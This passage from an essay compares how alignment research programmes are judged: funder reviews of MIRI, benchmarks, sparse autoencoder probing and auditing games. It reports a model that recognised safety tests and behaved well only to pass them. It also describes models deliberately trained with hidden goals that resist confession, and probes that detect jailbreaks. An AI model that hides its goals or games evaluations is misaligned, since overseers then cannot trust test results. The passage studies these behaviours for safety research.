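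Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers each, but the fourth had only one, because few people had the right background. MIRI had not yet released the fifth result, logical induction, and only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and everyone on the funder's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

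The funder divided the questions sensibly. It asked the outside academics how good, novel and difficult the arguments were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. It asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much such work would reduce the risk from AI.

The panel was hardly neutral on the second pair of questions. Open Philanthropy said its intuition was that safety research would work best when closely tied to the latest machine learning, which is nearly the core assumption of prosaic alignment. Christiano had worked on both programmes and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the alignment problem more deeply, but the *PLOS ONE* findings suggest he might also have been kinder to former collaborators, and his opinion alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

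The panel concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might support. Open Philanthropy called the second conclusion "particularly tentative". It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but recommended a single grant of $500,000. It recommended even this amount partly for reasons other than the papers, including MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review and the chance that the reviewers were wrong.

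### Judging difficulty

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of three of MIRI's papers. One of the four advisers did not agree to publication. Before the reviews came in, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated how likely outside reviewers were to call each paper good, bad or "meh".

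| Paper | Forecast chance of a "good" outside review | Outside reviewers on difficulty | Advisers on promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | "Fairly typical" from one, "less promising than usual" from the other |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
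| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | From a day or two to a few months | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

*Proof-Producing Reflection* concerns software that updates itself. Before installing a new version, the program should check a proof that the version is safe, and that version should be able to check its own successor. But Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any real power cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply trust every proof made in its own logic. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got round this by reducing the number of supported checks with each version. If the first version starts from strong enough assumptions, it can support $n$ rounds of checking, its successor $n-1$, and so on. They built the necessary logic into an existing proof-checking system but did not try it on a real self-updating program.

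The outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone". One of the advisers thought the paper was the most impressive they knew from MIRI, but added, "I feel really unexcited about this as safety research." The adviser could recognise good work from another school, but doubted its usefulness for a separate reason.

*Asymptotic Convergence* was much less popular. It studies how to learn which of several forecasters to trust when the answers arrive later and later. Suppose one question is asked at each step, and the answer to question $n$ arrives $e^n$ steps later. After 1,000 steps, only the first six answers have arrived. No method can reliably find the best forecaster with such delays, so the paper makes the problem easier by assuming that one forecaster already makes the best possible predictions. It then gives an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as that forecaster.

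One outside reviewer said that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. Both considered the main ideas simple. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares, responding from MIRI's side, accepted "pretty much all" of the harsher review, and later said that the proof had taken less than a week.

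The more patient reviewer also found gaps in the proof, including a step that treated a random quantity as if it were fixed. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. The other outside reviewer doubted the conclusion drawn from that example. These disputes are technical, and a mathematician from any school could work through the example and say who was right.

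So reviewers could judge the technical quality of a rival school's work fairly well. They may still have missed what MIRI cared about most. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned before the review that the ideas most useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have found them too. Soares later said something similar about the two weaker papers. He thought the hard part had been working out what to formalise, and that the proofs were easy after that. In hindsight, the difficulty of having an idea is certainly harder to judge than the difficulty of proving a theorem. But bad ideas can be simple too, so a funder can't treat an idea's simplicity as a sign that it will be useful.

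### Judging relevance

The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over successive stages. One outside reviewer objected that its running time is doubly exponential. A running time of $2^{2^n}$, for example, would mean 65,536 steps at stage 4 and over four billion at stage 5. The reviewer gave this as one reason to doubt that the work would help anyone make decisions with limited computing power. Soares replied that in this context "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress because existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot run on any computer. Both accepted the running time, but the reviewer was judging the algorithm as a possible tool, while Soares saw it as a step towards a definition.

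An adviser compared the same paper with work on Q-learning, a common way of training AI by trial and error. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good situations are, and researchers had recently corrected this with double Q-learning, which also improved performance. The adviser gave this as an example of what good research in the area should look like. The adviser was thus judging agent foundations by the model of a prosaic success, as one would expect from Kuhn's account of differing standards. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

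The advisers' main doubt was that future AI systems would reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Soares did not expect them to be theorem-provers either, but he thought logic was the best available tool for studying how a reasoner should handle questions it has no time to settle. He thought most of the disagreement came from two other beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

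Reading the five papers more carefully would not have settled either point. Someone who already thought developers could align AI by training and testing it would have found the papers less relevant, however good they were. The funder therefore learned much more from the verdict on relevance about what the advisers already believed than about MIRI's work.

One part of that verdict was more useful because the advisers stated a condition. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, and agent foundations has not led companies to replace it with something easier to understand. Events so far support the advisers on the second of Soares's two points. It is still unknown whether anyone can safely align much more capable systems without the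 understanding MIRI wanted.

### A verdict that MIRI predicted

MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' poor verdict was weak evidence that it had made little progress.

Suppose a funder starts out 50% confident that MIRI has made real progress. If the funder expects reviewers to be unimpressed 90% of the time when there is no progress, but only 30% of the time when there is, an unimpressed panel should reduce that confidence to 25%. MIRI was claiming, in effect, that the two percentages were much closer. If they are 90% and 80%, confidence falls only to 47%:

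$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.47$$

With the same figures, a favourable review would be stronger evidence. Reviewers would be impressed 20% of the time if there was progress and 10% of the time if there was not, so a favourable review would raise the funder's confidence that there was progress from 50% to 67%.

MIRI made its prediction before it saw the reviews, so it was not making the kind of after-the-fact excuse that Lakatos criticised. But the prediction's success does not support MIRI either, because anyone who thought the research was poor would have made the same prediction. The funder needed to know how much the reviewers' reactions depended on whether there had been progress. Soares's percentages give only the overall chance of each reaction. A record of how often outsiders had dismissed MIRI results that later proved important would have helped,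 but the programme was too young to have one.

Some of the reviews also suggest that outsiders could see more than MIRI expected. Soares had given *Proof-Producing Reflection* only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and its one outside reviewer admired it. The adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* was unenthusiastic, but noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two ideas of good reasoning and could imagine this leading to something more exciting. Soares thought that conflict, which later led to logical induction, was the most interesting thing about the paper and its companion, *Asymptotic Convergence*. So this adviser recognised a lead that was promising by MIRI's own standards without spending years on the subject.

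Dewey's case is harder for MIRI to explain. He had worked with MIRI before and spent about 100 hours on its agenda, but he remained unconvinced. One critic argued that if MIRI could not persuade someone like him, it was unlikely to persuade the wider field, and that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI sound like a mystical tradition. Soares said that the size of the gap with Dewey had surprised him, and that he had answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. He may be right, but a funder cannot distinguish a good argument that nobody can explain in 100 hours from a bad one.

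### Dewey's credences

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his reasoning about MIRI's attempt to describe how an AI should reason and make decisions. He reconstructed the case for this work as follows. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may eventually lose the ability to intervene. Without a satisfying description of how such a system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore work out the description first.

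Soares called this a decent summary, but said that small mistakes early in the design were more likely to leave developers with a system they could not align than to cause an immediate catastrophe. He compared them to an early 1970s choice about how C programs mark the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor at the time but was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he put the probability that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI at only about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness. He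 also worried that any approximation simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

Dewey also counted it against the programme that few AI researchers strongly supported it. Given both concerns, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Allowing for that alternative, he lowered his estimate from 20% to about 10%.

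This last reduction depends on how well Dewey expected a rival programme to do. He said his hopes for it relied heavily on Christiano's writing, and he called his own arguments for it "pretty loose". Someone who expected the programme to fail could accept his earlier reasoning and stay at 20%. His final figure therefore includes a judgement about prosaic alignment that a MIRI researcher would not have shared.

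Dewey was more careful than most reviewers about what other people's lack of interest shows. MIRI had also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, including when it faces copies of itself. He was fairly sure that this work was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he put down to social dynamics and poor communication. He recognised that the same causes might explain AI researchers' lack of interest in agent foundations, but gave three reasons for treating the cases differently. First, a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the decision theory and thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers for agent foundations. Second, the 2016 reviewers had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately and had praised some of them, which suggested that they were not dismissing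 the work because it was unfamiliar. Third, AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction.

His reasons are good, but the first is fragile because it rests on so few philosophers. By the same reasoning, the field's neglect of MIRI's work would have been much less worrying if a few well-qualified AI researchers had admired it.

Dewey thought 10% was high enough to justify some money. Few other funders were likely to support the work, so a grant could make a real difference if the theory turned out to matter. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep that possibility open, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

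### The later grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* reports that the grant was worth $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant, and was conditional on MIRI raising an equal amount elsewhere.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom other researchers generally considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that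 a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

If MIRI was right that good work would usually fail to impress outsiders, an enthusiastic outsider deserved more weight than another lukewarm one. How much more depends on how many people the funder had asked. Suppose each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being very enthusiastic about mediocre work, independently of the others. Among ten reviewers, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast is already 65%:

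$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Open Philanthropy did not say how many researchers it had approached about logical induction. It said that it would not usually make a comparable grant based on such a review alone, and that MIRI's history and unusual perspective also factored into its decision.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million over two years. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, but a committee now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2016 the funder had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The enthusiastic review had strengthened the case for the work's technical quality, but the disagreement about its relevance remained.

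Work on agent foundations continues, but by 2023 Soares had given up hope that it would be ready in time. That brings him closer to the advisers' view that the work would probably not help with the first very powerful systems. But the advisers had thought developers could probably manage without it, while Soares thought developers needed it.

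## Can a shared test decide between programmes?

When Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's work was relevant, no experiment available at the time could have proved them wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually settle their own arguments about methods with a contest. They agree on a task and a way to score it, everyone submits a program, and the best score wins. The standard example is a 2012 image-recognition contest, after which most of the field switched to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

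### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a database of over 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to sort images into 1,000 classes. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, describe how entrants switched to deep learning. Nobody used it in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 one team entered a deep learning network, AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

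Most computer vision researchers had ignored this kind of network until then. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning, and says that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood. This is close to Kuhn's account of how a school wins over its rivals. AlexNet solved a problem that other schools already cared about, and they had little basis for disputing the result because they had entered the same contest under the same rules.

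But the result showed only which program was best at labelling those images. Dotan and Milli point out that researchers took it to show that deep learning was the most promising way to do machine learning in general. They borrow a comparison from Lakatos. Newton's early theory of light concentrated on refraction and Huygens's on interference. An experiment on refraction might favour Newton, but it would be decisive only for someone who already thought refraction was the more important problem.

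Deep learning had also won contests before. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four in computer vision between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had far less effect. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet made a bigger impression partly because of its size. PASCAL VOC, an older and better established contest, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. When ImageNet first appeared, some researchers doubted the value of such a large collection because programs could not yet recognise even one kind of object well.

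ImageNet's size matters because one method may be better with a thousand examples and another with a million. Deep learning generally needs a lot of data and computing power, while methods such as support vector machines often do better with less. According to Dotan and Milli, ImageNet therefore changed the standard for comparing methods as well as which method led. Before 2012, the computing power used to train leading neural networks doubled about every two years, and afterwards it doubled about every three and a half months. Researchers came to treat large data sets and fast chips as the normal conditions for a comparison, and deep learning does best under those conditions. Other methods would have had a better chance if researchers had measured accuracy per unit of computing power. Dotan and Milli add that the choice of conditions is partly political, because expensive computing favours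 large companies and uses a lot of energy, and collecting so much data can threaten privacy.

They compare this to incommensurability, and argue that the usual replies to Kuhn do not help, because most, like Scheffler's, are about meaning. Supporters of rival types of machine-learning model disagree instead about which measurements to use. Nobody in the dispute over deep learning misunderstood what an error rate was. A type of model isn't a theory of what the world is like, so its supporters don't need a special vocabulary and don't live in a different world from their rivals.

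Their argument shows that one contest could not justify the whole shift to deep learning, but it does not show that the shift was a mistake. Researchers were betting that success with images would carry over to other problems, and later evidence could have gone against them. In 2020 Dotan and Milli still listed logical reasoning among the things that deep learning did less well. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson included solving mathematical theorems among deep learning's achievements. A researcher who cared only about reasoning had little reason to be impressed by AlexNet, but would have had better reasons later. None of this would have answered someone who objected to the energy use or the loss of privacy.

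### What benchmarks do to a field

Early AI research, as Koch and Peterson describe it, looked rather like alignment does now. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, researchers had many theories about how to make a machine think. Funders gave them large grants with little oversight, and rival camps argued unproductively. When the projects fell short of their promises, they lost much of their funding. The US government then pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest, and the defence research agency DARPA made benchmarks the norm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a standard data set split for training and evaluation, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard.

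Koch and Peterson contrast this "formal" evaluation with the "organic" kind that most sciences use for basic research. In organic evaluation, scientists judge a result over several years as they review it, cite it and try to build on it. They can weigh many values, and nobody is in charge. Formal evaluation gives a quick, clear answer but needs a central authority and usually measures only one or two things. AI benchmarks measured predictive accuracy and left out simplicity, efficiency, consistency with theory and whether anyone could explain the program's answers. Funders avoided having to combine these criteria by letting accuracy alone decide the ranking, which made it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

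Koch and Peterson concede that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders took over the agenda, and largely because they did. But they complain that the field became a monoculture devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their finding that several other approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after the deep learning boom of around 2014, which they attribute partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning. If researchers can publish well only by beating the best score, they wrote, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

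This approach would be harder for alignment funders to use than it was for DARPA. A program that did well on a military or commercial task was already useful to its sponsor, whereas a score on present models is mainly a proxy for an alignment funder.

Relying on a single programme is also riskier when the final test comes late. Neural networks could win the ImageNet contest in 2012 because a few people had kept working on them while most of the field worked on other methods. If funders had supported only the methods that led the contest in 2010, the winning network, AlexNet, might never have been built. If alignment funders drop every programme that scores badly on present models, they may have no alternative when the leading programme fails on a much stronger model.

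### Sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have had their own benchmark dispute, which concerned the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the main tool of the field's second wave.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. An SAE converts the list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. If $x$ is the original list, the SAE calculates $W$ new numbers, $z_1$ to $z_W$, called latents, and uses them to make an approximation:

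$$x \approx \hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_W d_W$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activations that the SAE learned in training. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of latents that are not zero})$$

The first part penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. The number $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between them. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for a single concept. For example, one latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model activates on mentions of living rooms.

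Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so researchers can't check the latents against one. They mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the paper's conference version, three of the four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. So an SAE can score well on reconstruction and still miss almost all the true features, at least on data of this kind.

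Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked instead whether SAEs helped with a practical task, training probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The researchers collected 113 such questions. Their ordinary probes used the activations directly, while their SAE probes used only the latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128. They expected the SAE probes to do better when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn a coincidence.

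The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, keeps whichever works best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. They then added SAE probes to the options. With plenty of good data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average result on new data got slightly worse. An extra option can worsen results because a method may do best on the validation set by luck.

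Kantamneni and colleagues made the task harder by reducing the training data to as few as two examples, making "yes" answers very rare or very common, or giving up to half the training examples the wrong label. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. On eight questions where the new texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

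Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried a single task that was more obviously important for safety. Their probes had to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into complying. They trained the probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

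| Probe | On familiar kinds of request | On 3,850 unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Perfect | Almost perfect (0.999 out of 1) |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Usually much worse |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The score is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Training the sparse autoencoder (SAE) further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had predicted the opposite result for unfamiliar requests.

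People who liked SAEs ran both studies, which makes the results more convincing. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says the team behind the larger study "really wanted SAEs to win". Their early results repeatedly looked good for SAEs, until they tried harder to find a strong simple method for comparison. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In one partial exception, researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse when the test used each latent's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues replied that an ordinary probe able to read the whole prompt could usually do as well.

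Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They said their own result alone would not have changed their minds, but other researchers had meanwhile found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from a model and for steering its behaviour. They still thought SAEs had uses, but doubted they would transform interpretability and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

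They also acknowledged that the test could explain little about why the SAEs lost. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost. It is also possible that their SAEs had failed to learn the concepts that make it up. The first explanation suggests a limit to the whole method, and the second a fault that someone might repair. A defender of SAEs could choose the second every time, as Lakatos allowed, but a long run of such defences without a new success would suggest that the programme was degenerating.

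The test may also have favoured the ordinary probe, which learns from labelled examples of the exact concept it has to find, while an SAE learns its latents without labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. For example, while inspecting their latents, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. They realised that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have passed the test by looking for question marks. They corrected the data so that the ordinary probe could not rely on question marks either, which means that SAEs had helped the probe to win. However, Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar faults without SAEs, so even this advantage is uncertain.

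### Proxy tasks and understanding

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, drew a general lesson from this episode in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. He and his colleagues argue that every project should aim at a definite step towards making AGI go well, and should measure its progress on a proxy task, which is a task on present models with an objective result. Success at a good proxy task should make researchers believe they are closer to the larger aim. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs, and in hindsight could not say what a somewhat better score meant.

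Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. By comparing just two prompts, researchers found a pattern of activations connected with this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, despite years of work, did no better. Without this comparison, it would have been hard to guess that the cruder method was good enough. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for grounding research in tasks like this one.

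Google DeepMind warns that people can optimise a proxy until it stops measuring what they care about. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie would score well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully.

More controversially, Nanda's team also want to judge attempts at complete understanding by their practical results. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends those attempts in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by comparing two ways to find a fault in software. A programmer can have the program print messages as it runs and guess from them what went wrong, or use a debugger to look directly at what the program is doing. The debugger often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from present models, and argues that researchers who know why a safety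 method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

Gao wants to measure understanding itself. In one of his tests, researchers remove every part of a model that their explanation leaves out, then check whether the behaviour they set out to explain stays the same. He sees rapid progress by this kind of standard. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. By late 2025, his team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised.

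One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable, because a powerful model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind and a partial explanation could always miss hidden structure that makes it wrong. The commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than other people's. Another commenter gave a better argument for Gao's side. If developers use a simple internal signal to correct a model, they may train it to hide the signal, whereas someone who understands the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead.

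*The pragmatic interpretability trap* gives a case in which a good score could hide a lack of understanding. In a recent method, one language model describes another's activations in ordinary words. Its inventors acknowledge that the description may include things the activations do not contain, and that they cannot tell which part of an activation produced which part of the description. The method might still help someone catch a misbehaving model, and so score well on a proxy task, without giving a trustworthy account of what the model was thinking.

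Each side has chosen a measure on which it can do well. Gao's test can't be applied to an ordinary probe, because a probe doesn't try to explain how the model works. A task with labelled examples strongly favours a probe, which needs little compute. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both, argues that each side captures something important and misses something.

Nanda's team have a good answer to the charge that tasks leave out understanding. A person who understands a model should be able to predict things about it that other people cannot, such as the smallest change to a prompt that will stop it from deceiving a user. Gao's own comparison of debuggers with printed messages supports them. If a debugger is better, programmers who use one should find faults sooner, and anyone can time them. The harder disagreement is about when understanding should become useful. The pragmatists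 want results within about ten years and useful steps along the way. If some kinds of understanding become useful only with AI very unlike today's, no present task will fully measure their value.

### Searching for a planted goal

An auditing game is an attempt to test understanding directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal. Teams who did not know the goal then searched for it by different methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped to extract it, and Google DeepMind counts this among the useful things SAEs have done. But semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning without looking inside the model, also worked well. As with probes, the success of SAEs was less impressive when compared with that of a simple method.

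The organisers of the game know the right answer because they planted it, which solves a problem that SAE research had from the start. An auditor can look for the answer in any way the rules permit. But a single model is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent with different sets of tools investigates them in place of the human teams. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, and so relied on its behaviour rather than its internal computations.

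The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the audited model was trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) makes this its main claim about "model organisms", the field's name for models that researchers train to have a known flaw.

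*Pando* (2026) describes a more controlled version. The researchers train a model to follow a decision rule, such as buying a car only if it is cheap or nearly new. They make sure that a few of the model's answers are not enough to work out the whole rule, so that a tool for looking inside the model has something to add. One AI agent sees ten decisions and the tool's output, then writes down its guess at the rule. A second agent uses that guess to predict 90 other decisions. The more these predictions improve on those made from the ten decisions alone, the more the tool must have revealed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeats this procedure with nine tools and 80 rules, planting each rule with two kinds of training so that it can separate the quality of a tool from the effect of the training.

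*Pando* argues that failures in such an easy setting are informative, because a tool that cannot find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a complicated natural one. This is plausible but not certain, because a rule learned in brief extra training may be stored differently from a goal that develops over the whole of training, and a tool could be better at finding the goal. Google DeepMind's team likes auditing games but also considers constructed models artificial enough that researchers may study quirks that will not generalise.

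### Four conditions

These cases suggest what a shared test would need if it is to persuade more than one school.

The rival schools should accept a shared test beforehand and agree on what each possible result would mean. Entrants to the ImageNet contest had accepted the scoring, but nobody had agreed that the winning approach should be adopted in the rest of machine learning. Experts in evaluation could not easily decide what the results mean, because they are divided into schools too. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) identifies six approaches to evaluating AI, which often develop in isolation and use conflicting terms.

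A shared test should have a right answer that someone can know without relying on any of the methods being tested. Reconstruction scores don't meet this condition, because they measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does what it was trained to do, not whether its latents are real.

The task should not favour one method, the way large data sets helped deep learning and labelled examples helped ordinary probes. A biased test can still be informative if the favoured side loses. Kantamneni and colleagues chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to do well, so their failure was stronger evidence against them. *Pando* similarly gives tools that look inside a model a better chance than they would have if the model's answers revealed the rule.

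Finally, both schools should accept the result as evidence about the systems they care about. This was easier for ImageNet, where researchers at least wanted a program that could recognise images.

| Test | Accepted beforehand | Answer known independently | Not suited to one method | Relevant to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 | The scoring, but not the wider conclusion | Yes | No, its size helped deep learning | For image recognition |
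| SAE probing, 2025 | Only by the researchers who ran it | Yes, apart from some bad labels | No, labels helped ordinary probes | Disputed |
| Auditing game, 2025 | By the teams who took part | Yes | Mostly | Within interpretability and prosaic alignment |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Not by rival schools | Yes | Mostly, but scores depend on the training | Within interpretability and prosaic alignment |

The auditing games come closest, but no agent foundations team took part in them, and the second and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. Organisers know a model's hidden goal because they planted it in a system they could control. Soares would say that such a system resembles his pretend dictator, so finding its goal may reveal little about a system with real power. A test on a more powerful system that developed its goals more naturally would be more relevant to him, but no one could be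 as sure what those goals were.

In a better auditing game, agent foundations researchers could choose the goals and the training, and predict in writing which goals the usual methods would miss and why. Prosaic and interpretability researchers would then search for the goals, while a third party held the answers. If they found the goals they were expected to miss, the agent foundations researchers' prediction would have failed on a test they designed themselves. If they missed those goals and found the others, prosaic researchers would have the kind of experimental evidence they ask for that the theory can identify a weakness in their methods. The two schools could accept either result and still disagree about whether a much more capable system would be harder to search.

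## Can bets and structured disputes settle the disagreement?

Two people can agree on how to read a result even if they share few concepts. Researchers who define "AGI" differently can still estimate how likely a program is to win a gold medal in next summer's mathematics contest, and accept the judges' marks. Feyerabend's crucial test likewise only required the two camps to accept the same measurements.

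In a bet, each side states its odds before the event. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define a more demanding method, *adversarial collaboration*, as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. In the most careful cases, the scientists also agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean for their theories.

### The search for a bet

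In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in writing about Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected it to be smooth, while Yudkowsky expected it to be sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

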